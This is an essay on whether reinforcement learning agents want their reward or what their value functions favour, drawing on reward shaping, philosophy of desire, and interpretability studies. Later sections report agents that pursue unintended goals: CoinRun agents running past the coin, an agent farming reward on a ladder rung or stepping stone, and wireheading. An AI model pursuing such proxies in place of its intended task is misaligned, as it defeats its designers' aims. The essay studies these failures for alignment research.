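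The essay *Two notions of a goal* offers a compromise. It grants that agents don't usually pursue reward itself, and calls what they do pursue "target states". It still counts reward as a goal in a second sense, as a "success metric" that an agent uses to find out which states are worth pursuing. The main argument for this second sense concerns agents that never stop learning. A robot that knows a button produces coffee but has never tried a nearby lever must weigh reliable coffee against the chance of finding something better, and reward lets it compare the two.

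The argument works for an agent that estimates the benefit of exploring, but many agents don't. A Q-learning robot may try the lever only because its program picks a random action one time in twenty.

### When there is no reward

The deployed robot also poses a problem for the learning-based theory, because it keeps fetching coffee after its reward function is gone. A defender could reply that desires can survive while something blocks their effects. If a drug stopped Nora from learning for an afternoon, she would presumably still want tea, because the mechanism by which tea drives her learning would still be there.

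This defence covers only some deployed agents. Two engineers might each freeze a robot's weights, with one leaving the reward program running and the other deleting it. On this defence, the first robot is like Nora and wants coffee, but the second doesn't, even though the two would act identically in every possible situation while their weights stayed frozen. The view is coherent, but it gives the first robot a desire that plays no part in what it does.

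The current reward function can be poor evidence of what a deployed agent wants. Suppose an engineer plans to retrain a coffee-fetching robot next month and has already edited its reward function to reward fetching tea. Anyone who read the edited file would conclude that the robot wants tea, but the robot would still fetch coffee. The old file would have led to a better prediction because it shaped the policy the robot still uses. As *Two notions of a goal* points out, an agent's best guesses about what leads to reward stop changing when training stops. The relevant reward function for a deployed agent is therefore the one that trained it, and it is relevant only to the extent that the agent learned what it rewarded.

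### Many reward functions, one behaviour

Engineers often add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, but this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

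In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method that avoids the problem. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state, and adds to the reward for each step the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

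[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change this amount, because it depends only on where the agent starts. For any policy, therefore,

new V(s) = old V(s) − Φ(s), and

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

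Every action value in a state shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays the best and the advantages stay the same.

Now let the coffee robot's engineer set the potential to 0.5 at the open door, D, and 0 everywhere else. Opening the door earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Reaching the coffee earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The value of D drops from 1 to 0.5, and the value of the closed door, S, is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Other potentials give stranger results:

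| Potential at S | Potential at D | Reward for waiting | Reward for opening the door | Reward for the coffee | V(S) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button is better than waiting by 0.09 in every row, so a robot that has learned any of these tasks well will press at once. But if we read each reward function as a list of wants, we would say the first robot wants coffee, the third wants an open door and doesn't care about coffee, and the fourth wants only to avoid waiting.

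Other changes to a reward function also leave the best behaviour unchanged. One can double every reward or, if an action has several possible results, move reward from one result to another while keeping the average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers agents that follow a standard formula for choosing better actions more often, without always choosing the best one. It shows that two reward functions produce the same policy in such an agent if and only if they differ only by potential-based shaping, by moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same, or by both. Many more reward functions fit an agent that always picks one of its best actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that a reward of 0 everywhere can fit any policy, since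 every action is then equally good.

The engineer can look up which function is in the program, but the answer may make no difference to the robot. Although shaping can speed up learning, a learning-based theorist may be unable to tell the functions apart by how the robot learned. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, given the same experiences, an agent that learns action values from shaped rewards makes exactly the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by the potential. The two agents also choose each action with the same probability under almost all the usual rules for choosing.

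The same holds for the robot's state values. One robot gets rewards of 0.45 for the door and 0.5 for the coffee, and its value estimates start at 0. Its prediction errors in the first episode are 0.45 and 0.5. A second robot gets only the original reward of 1 for the coffee, but its estimate for D starts at 0.5. Its errors in the first episode are also 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the learning-based theory, the first robot wants the door open partly for its own sake and the second wants only the coffee, although the same prediction errors drive their learning.

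The objection is limited because the functions are equivalent only if the engineer applies the formula to every step the robot could take. Suppose the engineer instead writes a short list: 0.45 for opening the door, 0.5 for the coffee, and 0 for everything else. The list matches the formula until the coffee is missing. Leaving the open door without coffee then earns −0.5 under the formula, which, once discounted, cancels the 0.45 for opening the door. It earns 0 under the list, so a robot that was still learning would keep opening the door just for the 0.45. Considering a wider range of situations can therefore rule out some reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far.

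The robot's preferences, if it has any, could also distinguish the two reward functions. Bowling and colleagues can determine the reward up to its scale because their agent ranks all histories, including those it never gets to choose between. Under the original rewards, starting at the open door (1) is better than starting at the closed one (0.9). With a potential of 0.5 at D, starting at the closed door is better (0.9 versus 0.5). A person could tell us which start she prefers, but the robot never chooses where to start, so we can't learn from its behavior at the door whether it prefers one.

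### Reward as evidence of value

So far, reward has played two roles. It teaches the agent, and it is supposed to be what the agent is trying to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that in humans and other animals, different things play these roles. A teaching signal should be simple and innate, like the response to a sweet taste. If such signals were also what people ultimately sought, science and love would only be means of getting them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. But people tend to see such behaviour as a problem, and can resist it when they reflect.

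De Font-Reaulx holds that reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to estimate distance, though the estimate is about the distance and not the signals. A person can disregard a pleasure she knows is artificial, just as she can disregard what her eyes suggest when she knows a picture is an optical illusion. She can also change how much she values something without any new reward, for example by wanting a donut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

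Formally, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each step. The agent never observes θ and must rely on reward signals. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same. De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning can find the correct values if the signals are right on average. It fails if the signals are systematically wrong, as when someone's basic value lies in healthy eating but their reward signals come from sugar.

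This explains how a teaching signal could be informative about what an agent wants without being what it wants. It is harder to say whether a given agent is like this. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and he denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. But a simple temporal-difference robot updates its estimates in the same way whether we call the signal evidence or the target. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only when the robot has grounds to distrust a signal. A robot that flipped the switch, realised that the switch had produced the 1, and left its estimates unchanged would be treating reward as evidence. The model-free robot can't do that, so it raises its estimate and flips the switch again.

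### Reward as progress towards a goal

In *Where does value come from?* (2019), the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield reverse the usual order and derive reward from the agent's goals. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A program that plays a video game receives points through a dedicated channel, but an animal receives no such points for eating an apple. It has only the taste and has to work out for itself how good that is.

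Their solution extends an old theory of hunger and thirst. The animal keeps track of its current state and of a desired state, or setpoint, along several dimensions, which for humans may include wealth or professional status as well as food and water. If δ is the distance between the current and desired states, reward is the amount by which a step reduces that distance:

R = δ before the step − δ after the step.

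Suppose the robot has a setpoint of one cup of coffee. Fetching the first cup reduces the distance from 1 to 0 and earns a reward of 1, as it would under the engineer's rule. Fetching a second cup takes the robot past its setpoint and earns −1, whereas the engineer's rule would give another 1. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel as they do for the shaping rewards, so the total reward is the starting distance minus the final distance. The robot therefore maximises reward by ending up as close to its setpoint as possible.

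In support, Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people built up a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants. They were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices reflected both the size of the offers and the current imbalance, and activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield call this evidence preliminary, partly because the animals were ultimately worth money. They also acknowledge that pleasure sometimes motivates behaviour without any setpoint, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert.

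If they are right about animals, a reward function is excellent evidence of desire, because it follows from what the animal wants. But they admit that they don't know where goals such as becoming a lawyer come from. Reinforcement learning would normally explain a new goal by the reward it promises, but that would be circular here, because they explain reward by goals. This is de Font-Reaulx's main objection. Acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at before the goal exists.

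### From animals to machines

The reward paradox doesn't arise for most machines, because an engineer supplies the reward. An animal's reward must be generated within the animal, so Juechems and Summerfield have reason to look for its source in the animal's goals. A machine's reward may come from a goal that the engineer has but the machine lacks. Some artificial agents generate their own rewards, for instance for exploring unfamiliar places, but Juechems and Summerfield note that these usually supplement the external reward instead of replacing it.

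Animals also keep learning, so whatever produces their rewards continues to affect what they do. A machine that never stopped learning would share this feature, and engineers can deliberately build in other similarities. If the coffee robot stored a setpoint of one cup and compared possible actions by how close they would bring it to that setpoint, its reward function and its choices would both depend on the setpoint, so the function would be good evidence of what the robot was trying to do. If the engineer instead used the setpoint only to compute rewards in training and then deployed a fixed policy, the robot would press the button each morning however many cups it had already fetched.

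## Is the learned value function what the agent wants?

A deployed robot may no longer have a reward function, but if it chooses by action values, it must still store those values. Suppose the coffee robot learned by Q-learning and an engineer has since stopped its training. Editing its old reward function would not change what it does at the closed door. But if the engineer raises its estimate for waiting from 0.81 to 0.95, above the 0.9 for pressing the button, the robot waits instead of pressing the button.

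In this design, the value estimates are inside the agent, remain after training and determine its actions. They also exist before the robot moves, as Pober thinks a desire must. They reflect what the robot has learned, which may differ from what the engineer meant to teach. If there is better coffee behind a second door that the robot never tried, the reward function assigns more reward to choosing that door, but the robot's value estimate is higher for the first door, so it goes there.

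### Byrnes's account of a planning agent

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this idea for agents that plan in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His agent learns to predict what will happen and how much reward it will get, both at the next step (its reward model) and over the longer run (its value function). It can't consult the true reward function about a plan it hasn't tried, so it has to compare plans using its own estimates, and it finds out the actual reward only when the reward arrives.

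Byrnes pictures this agent as two characters. Dedra decides everything according to her desires, but starts out with none. A little demon sees the reward signal and edits her desires to match. If Dedra gives an event 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes whatever she was thinking about less desirable. It doesn't understand the world or what her desires are about, so it can only follow rules of thumb like this one. In the actual program, Dedra's desires are the value function and the reward model, and the demon is the rule that corrects them after a prediction error. Byrnes regards the whole system as a reward maximiser, but Dedra, the part that plans, usually wants other things.

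*Reward Function Design* gives the example of a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. They judge the plan beforehand, using what they have already learned to value. Some people also change their rewards to fit their values, for instance by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

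The account also explains how an agent could know about its reward signal without wanting it. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain reward signals. Years later, she learns that certain activity in her brain predicts the same signals. But the candy already predicts them, so no prediction error remains to make the thought of the brain activity attractive. Byrnes doesn't treat this as a guarantee. If an agent is thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, the signal may get some of the credit, and the agent may come to want it a little, along with many other things.

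A planning agent also judges changes to itself by its present values. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes imagines a supervillain threatening to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon would not make herself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because she evaluates that plan by what she cares about now. He adds that people often fail at this.

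Byrnes uses "desire" to cover everything that leads an agent to take one available option over another, and he treats it as almost a tautology that the brain picks the more desirable plan. On this usage, someone who claims to have exercised without wanting to must have found some way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable. Pleasure-based theorists would not accept that, and a definition can't settle their dispute with action-based theorists. But the claim about mechanism doesn't depend on the word "desire". In a planner of this kind, learned estimates determine which plan is chosen, and reward can only change the estimates afterwards.

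The more accurate the value estimates are, the less this separates the agent's desires from reward. If the estimates matched future reward in every possible situation, even when someone had tampered with the reward signal, an agent that followed them would behave exactly like one that wanted reward. Byrnes's account is most useful when the match is imperfect. He also limits it to agents whose designers built planning in, and writes that a model-free agent may or may not learn to plan.

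### Is a value estimate only a belief?

After its first episode, the coffee robot estimated the value of the open door at 0.5. The correct value was 1, and experience corrected the estimate. Beliefs can be corrected in this way but desires can't, which is why Arpaly and Schroeder would not count value estimates as desires. Pober answers that a desire differs from a belief in what the agent should do with it, but this answer needs more detail before it can be applied to a machine.

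The Q-learning robot's program contains a table of estimates and a rule for choosing the action with the highest one. Suppose an engineer keeps the table but reverses the rule, so that the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate. The robot now waits at the door forever. The table is still correct about what the best course of action would earn, but we wouldn't conclude from the entry of 0.9 that this robot wants to press the button. An action value is a forecast, and it starts to resemble a desire only when the rest of the program uses it to choose actions with high values.

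This fits Haas's view that minds evaluate facts as well as represent them. A forecast of rain is equally useful to someone who wants rain and someone who dreads it, but an action value in a robot with the usual rule for choosing actions already counts for or against an action.

A critic could reply that the desire must then lie in the rule, so that every such robot wants as much reward as possible and its table holds beliefs about how to get it. Some designs do separate beliefs from desires. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that divides its confidence among several utility functions, one of which is the true one, and treats each reward it observes as evidence about which. A chess agent of this kind may not know at first which positions are good. Its estimates of their value really are beliefs, and its constant aim is to do well by the true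 function, whichever that is.

The coffee robot has no such extra layer. Apart from the numbers in its table, nothing in it represents reward as something to get. A robot that fetched tea would use the same rule, "take the highest", and would differ only in its table. If either robot wants something in particular, its table has to be part of the explanation.

### Whether wants can depend on the policy

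Because values depend on the policy, the closed door has a value of 0.9 for a robot that always presses the button and about 0.82 for one that tosses a coin. It would be strange to conclude that the first robot wants coffee more, just as Nora doesn't want tea less on days when she is slow at making it.

Learning methods differ in which policy they use to update their value estimates. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, by the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024), contrasts Q-learning with SARSA. Q-learning updates an estimate as if the agent will next take the action that looks best, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, which may be a random move made to explore.

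The difference can change behaviour. Suppose that two corridors lead to the coffee. The long one takes three steps and is completely safe. The short one takes two steps but passes an open stairwell, where during training one step in ten is a random move that sends the robot down the stairs, for a reward of −5. Q-learning gives these values:

short corridor: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

long corridor: 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

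SARSA gives the long corridor the same 0.81, but it takes the falls into account:

short corridor: 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5)) = 0.36

The Q-learning robot therefore takes the short corridor and the SARSA robot takes the long one. If the engineer then stopped training and switched off the random moves, neither robot would fall, but the SARSA robot would still take the long corridor.

A defender of the value function can reply that people's preferences also depend on how they expect to behave. Someone who tends to finish a whole packet of biscuits may prefer not to keep any at home, even if she likes biscuits as much as anyone. Similarly, both robots can want coffee but prefer different corridors because they learned from different expectations about their own steps. This is a good reply about the choice of means, but the defender must also accept that a value combines what the agent wants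 with a prediction of its own behaviour, so a higher value need not indicate a stronger desire.

### High values for stepping stones

If we read the robot's value function as a list of wants, the robot most wants the door to be open, which has a value of 1, and least wants to have got the coffee, which has a value of 0. Yet only getting the coffee earns a reward. Potential-based shaping adds to the difficulty because it can lower the door's value to 0 as well.

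Part of the oddity disappears if we value steps instead of states. The step that reaches the coffee is worth its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the step that opens the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Reaching the coffee now has the higher value, but opening the door is worth almost as much.

One reply is that people want means as well as ends. The dentist's patient wants an appointment, but not for its own sake. Likewise, a high value for the open door is misleading only if we take it for an intrinsic desire. But then we can't tell from the value function which of the agent's wants are intrinsic. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and may end up wanting it for itself. In a model-free robot, the same number could represent either kind of want.

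While the robot is still learning, taking the coffee away can show whether its estimate for the open door comes from the coffee or from a reward for the door itself. If it comes from the coffee, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate would fall from 1 to 0.5 in the next episode, then to 0.25, and so on towards 0. If the door earned its own reward, the estimate would stay high. Once training has stopped, the estimate stays at 1 in either case.

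Byrnes's planning agent does better here because it has a reward model as well as a value function. Byrnes explains that an agent with only a value function can't tell whether a sharp drop in value during an imagined plan means that its estimates contradict each other or that it should expect a reward at that point. In the coffee task, the value drops from 1 to 0 at the coffee, and a predicted reward of 1 accounts for the drop. Someone who could read both parts of the agent would see that it predicts a reward for the coffee and none for the door.

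He also describes a variation that would reveal more than a single learned value, which gives only a total. The agent learns dozens of separate assessments of a plan, such as how much food it will lead to, and a simple formula combines them. The formula adds points for food when the agent is hungry and subtracts them when it is full.

### What happens when a means is taken for an end

Even a small confusion between means and ends can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies programs that learn a reward function from a person's choices. Its first example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

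Their main example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave has only a small probability of success. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone, where it gets a reward of −1 at each step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. A state's value here is how much more total reward the agent can expect from that state than from the common state, if the agent always moves on.

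| State | Reward | Value | 95% reward and 5% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps for a full round and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose a program instead trains the agent on the mixture in the last column. Under the mixture, a full round earns an average of 1.02 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 3.9. The agent stays there, so its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, leads to this outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

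They also show how value gets into a learned reward function. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The program is designed as if people judge each clip only by the rewards in it. If people also consider the rewards they expect after it ends, the learned reward function includes those too. When the clips are single steps and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function equals the person's value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

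Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues present this as an illustration. Their theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real environments.

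*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) finds the same confusion in the usual methods for inferring from behaviour what people want. These methods represent everything a person values as reward, which leaves out why she values it. The paper argues that a program needs those reasons to work out what she would value in new situations.

Both papers are about machines that misread people, but a person could misread a machine in the same way. Suppose an engineer concludes from the coffee robot's value function that the robot wants the door open, and builds a second robot that gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the open doorway and 1 for the coffee. If the second robot can stay in the doorway indefinitely, staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while fetching the coffee at once is worth 1, so it never fetches the coffee. Potential-based shaping avoids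 this problem because its added rewards cancel out.

### Values in how an agent divides up its options

Aronowitz argues that neither reward nor learned value can be all that a person values. People have to divide the possibilities into options before they can assign numbers to them, and Aronowitz holds that in humans and other animals, values are also found in this division, the state space.

Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings match her beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have chosen a different meal. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and still values part of her old life.

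Aronowitz argues against the suggestion that Masha's way of dividing up lunch is only a trace of what she used to value. The suggestion would be plausible, Aronowitz says, if people's divisions followed from their current rewards, but the evidence is against this. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion. People's divisions have intelligible causes, such as language and personal history, and the divisions affect what people choose.

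It is less clear that this makes them values, since beliefs and habits of attention also affect choices. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. When buying windows, he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters far more to birds. We could say that he cares about birds and overlooked the coating. Aronowitz says that he is ambivalent, which implies that he could resolve the conflict either by thinking more about coatings or by caring less about birds. She also says that someone who picks up a bird lover's way of dividing things thereby gains a reason to start caring about birds, though she admits she isn't sure how intuitive this is.

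She also makes an exception for simple designed agents. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to get out of hedge mazes quickly. The engineer can choose among state spaces by a formula that Aronowitz takes from work on human planning:

value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it.

A robot that finds its way through a hedge maze needs only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges has to represent their height. One could guess each robot's purpose from its state space. But Aronowitz accepts that the state space only reflects the reward and adds no further values, because the engineer chose it to suit the reward.

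The coffee robot is an agent of this simple kind, but its state space is still useful evidence. Its states record whether the door is open, but not whether someone is asleep behind it. The same table entries apply whether the robot wakes a sleeper with the buzzer or opens the door onto an empty room, so no values in the table could show that the robot wants to wake anyone or let anyone sleep.

### Four designs compared

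How much a value estimate reveals about an agent's desires depends heavily on what the agent does with it after training.

| Design | Role of the value estimate after training | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Network of action values | Selects the action | The agent can't choose |
| Value network used in search | Scores positions that the agent might reach | The search needs another way to compare positions |
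| Actor trained with a critic | None | Behaviour stays the same |
| Policy trained without a critic | There is no estimate | There is nothing to delete |

The best-known example of the first design is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari games. It takes in the screen and produces an action value for each possible move. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses the second design. It searches through possible continuations of the game, and its value network estimates how good the resulting positions are.

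Butlin compares these two programs in his talk on valenced experience, meaning conscious experience that feels good or bad, so he is not asking whether they have desires. He proposes that a valenced experience evaluates something present or imagined, motivates a fitting response to it, and probably informs further thought instead of causing action directly. Leaving consciousness aside, AlphaGo's value network seems to fit this description well. It evaluates possible future positions, and its evaluations make the program more likely to choose moves that lead to good ones, without any reward or learning during the game. Butlin does not settle whether these evaluations are valenced experiences, but he concludes that many evaluative states in AI systems are candidates, and he sees no reason to require continued training.

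He is more doubtful about the DQN. Its action values come at the end of evaluation, so he thinks they are more like feelings of motivation than like experiences of something as good or bad. This may not be a disadvantage for a theory of desire, because on action-based theories being motivated is close to what desire is. But a DQN's estimate attaches to a move, such as going left, and the network need not represent what that move will lead to. AlphaGo's estimates attach to positions, and its search connects its moves to those positions, which is closer to wanting an outcome and doing what leads to it. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin likewise argues that reinforcement learning systems can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model can do something that might reasonably count as acting for reasons.

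Not everyone thinks search is enough for an agent to want something. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that intuitively doesn't "really care" about anything. It proposes that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler ones, which AlphaGo seems to lack. If so, the value network can show which positions AlphaGo is steering towards, but not that AlphaGo cares about reaching them.

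In the third design, the case for the value function is much weaker. The engineer could delete the critic without changing the agent's behaviour, so the critic is in the same position as a reward function that the engineer has switched off. It may still be evidence of what the agent wants, since it helped to train the actor. But the actor may have learned something else, and researchers have found trained agents in which the actor's behaviour doesn't match the critic's value estimates.

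An agent trained without a critic has only the value function that an observer calculates for its policy. An observer can also calculate one for the robot that decides by tossing a coin. That function correctly predicts how much reward the robot will get, and it would be the same if the robot had never learned anything.

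## Do trained agents pursue what their reward and value functions favour?

During the robot's training, the coffee is always behind the door, so the robot's behaviour can't show whether it is pursuing the coffee or just the place behind the door. An engineer could find out by moving the coffee. Researchers have run similar experiments on agents that play video games and solve mazes, and the agents have often gone skilfully to the wrong place.

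### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn to deal with obstacles in general rather than memorise a route.

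The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization. An agent in a new setting still acts competently but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what the reward function rewards. An agent that gets stuck or dies fails instead from lack of ability.

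*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that an agent can end up with an undesired goal even when the designer has specified the task correctly. The CoinRun agent, for example, had a correct reward function but pursued something else. Marklund and colleagues describe an Atari agent that did pursue what its learned reward function favoured, but that function was wrong. In the game *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, apparently because the function gave it credit for almost catching him.

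The coin had some influence on the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it in the test. The reward function was the same in both cases, so one would also have to know what the training levels looked like to predict which agent would go for the coin.

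### Where the actor and the critic part ways

Langosco and colleagues checked whether the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned the same thing. They collected the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. An actor heading for the states that the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The reward function favoured the coin, the critic favoured the place beside the wall, and the actor moved right, so anyone who tried to read the agent's desires from these three parts would get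 three different answers.

It is less clear that the agent had three conflicting goals. In training, reaching the coin ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic received any evidence about what lay beyond the wall. The actor learned to move right because that had always brought the reward closer, and the critic learned to give a high estimate next to the wall because the agent had always been there just before the reward. Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having an objective of its own, but the critic doesn't choose actions. Its high estimate at the wall may just be a forecast that was correct in training and became false when the coin moved.

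*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a more recent project, had to correct a similar mistake. It studies agents whose reward depends on how much they reduce an internal need, some of which "farm" the reward instead of solving their task. An early round of the work took the critic's value estimates, which rose with need, as evidence that the critic preferred farming. The project withdrew this claim after finding that the return itself includes a term for the current need, which makes the estimates rise with need even in agents that solve the task. A high value estimate can therefore result from how the return is calculated, without being evidence of a preference.

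In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes instead attributes goal misgeneralization to a learned value function that approximates reward in familiar situations but departs from it in unfamiliar ones. A planning agent would then act on those mistaken values. This would explain an agent that stopped at the wall, but not one that went through, because the CoinRun agent's behaviour departed from its value estimates too. The wall test is therefore evidence against using the critic to predict what this kind of agent will do, but not against Byrnes's claim about planners.

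The test could not have come out this way with Q-learning either. If a Q-learning agent walks through the wall, its estimate for moving right must be higher than its estimates for the other actions there.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the wall test, so the direct evidence that an actor and a critic can favour different things comes from one game. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured what information each network kept. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 23% more about which action the agent had just taken. The critic's network held 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action.

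Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an assembly line that accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. To act well, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward, it also needs to know how many parts are still to come. Garcin and colleagues studied information rather than goals, and the actor and critic in the CoinRun agent shared most of their network. Still, if acting and predicting reward need different information, there is no general reason to expect the actor and critic to respond alike when the environment changes.

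### What a value function responds to

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examines a CoinRun agent that sees one small image at a time and produces both a value estimate and a choice of action. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the estimate is roughly the agent's chance of completing the level. The researchers used attribution, which calculates how much each part of an image raises or lowers the network's output. They found that the agent detects coins, enemies and buzzsaws and uses them to compute the estimate.

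The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights so that it would no longer detect buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, since the original agent failed 32.2% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible.

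This is good evidence about what the network detects, but weaker evidence about what the agent wants. The edited layer feeds the actor as well as the critic, so the extra collisions don't show that the agent dodged buzzsaws because they lowered its value estimate. It is also unclear whether the estimate responds to coins themselves, because the coin in this agent's levels was always at the end, and the false coin appeared next to a wall. Attribution can show that the estimate rises when a coin is in view, but separating the coin's effect from that of its usual surroundings requires moving the coin. When Langosco and colleagues did so, the coin made no visible difference to their critic. The results need not conflict, because the two agents learned from slightly different versions of the game and the earlier one trained for ten times as long.

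A value function can also predict reward accurately for reasons that have little to do with the coins and dangers in a game. The researchers trained another agent on only 100 levels. Its value function predicted reward very accurately on those levels, but the estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. The agent completed more than 99.9% of the levels it had trained on, but only 62% of new ones.

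### Goals inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals in the part of the network that chooses actions. They studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five region in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

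Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. For the same number of steps from the fork, the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance was shorter. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

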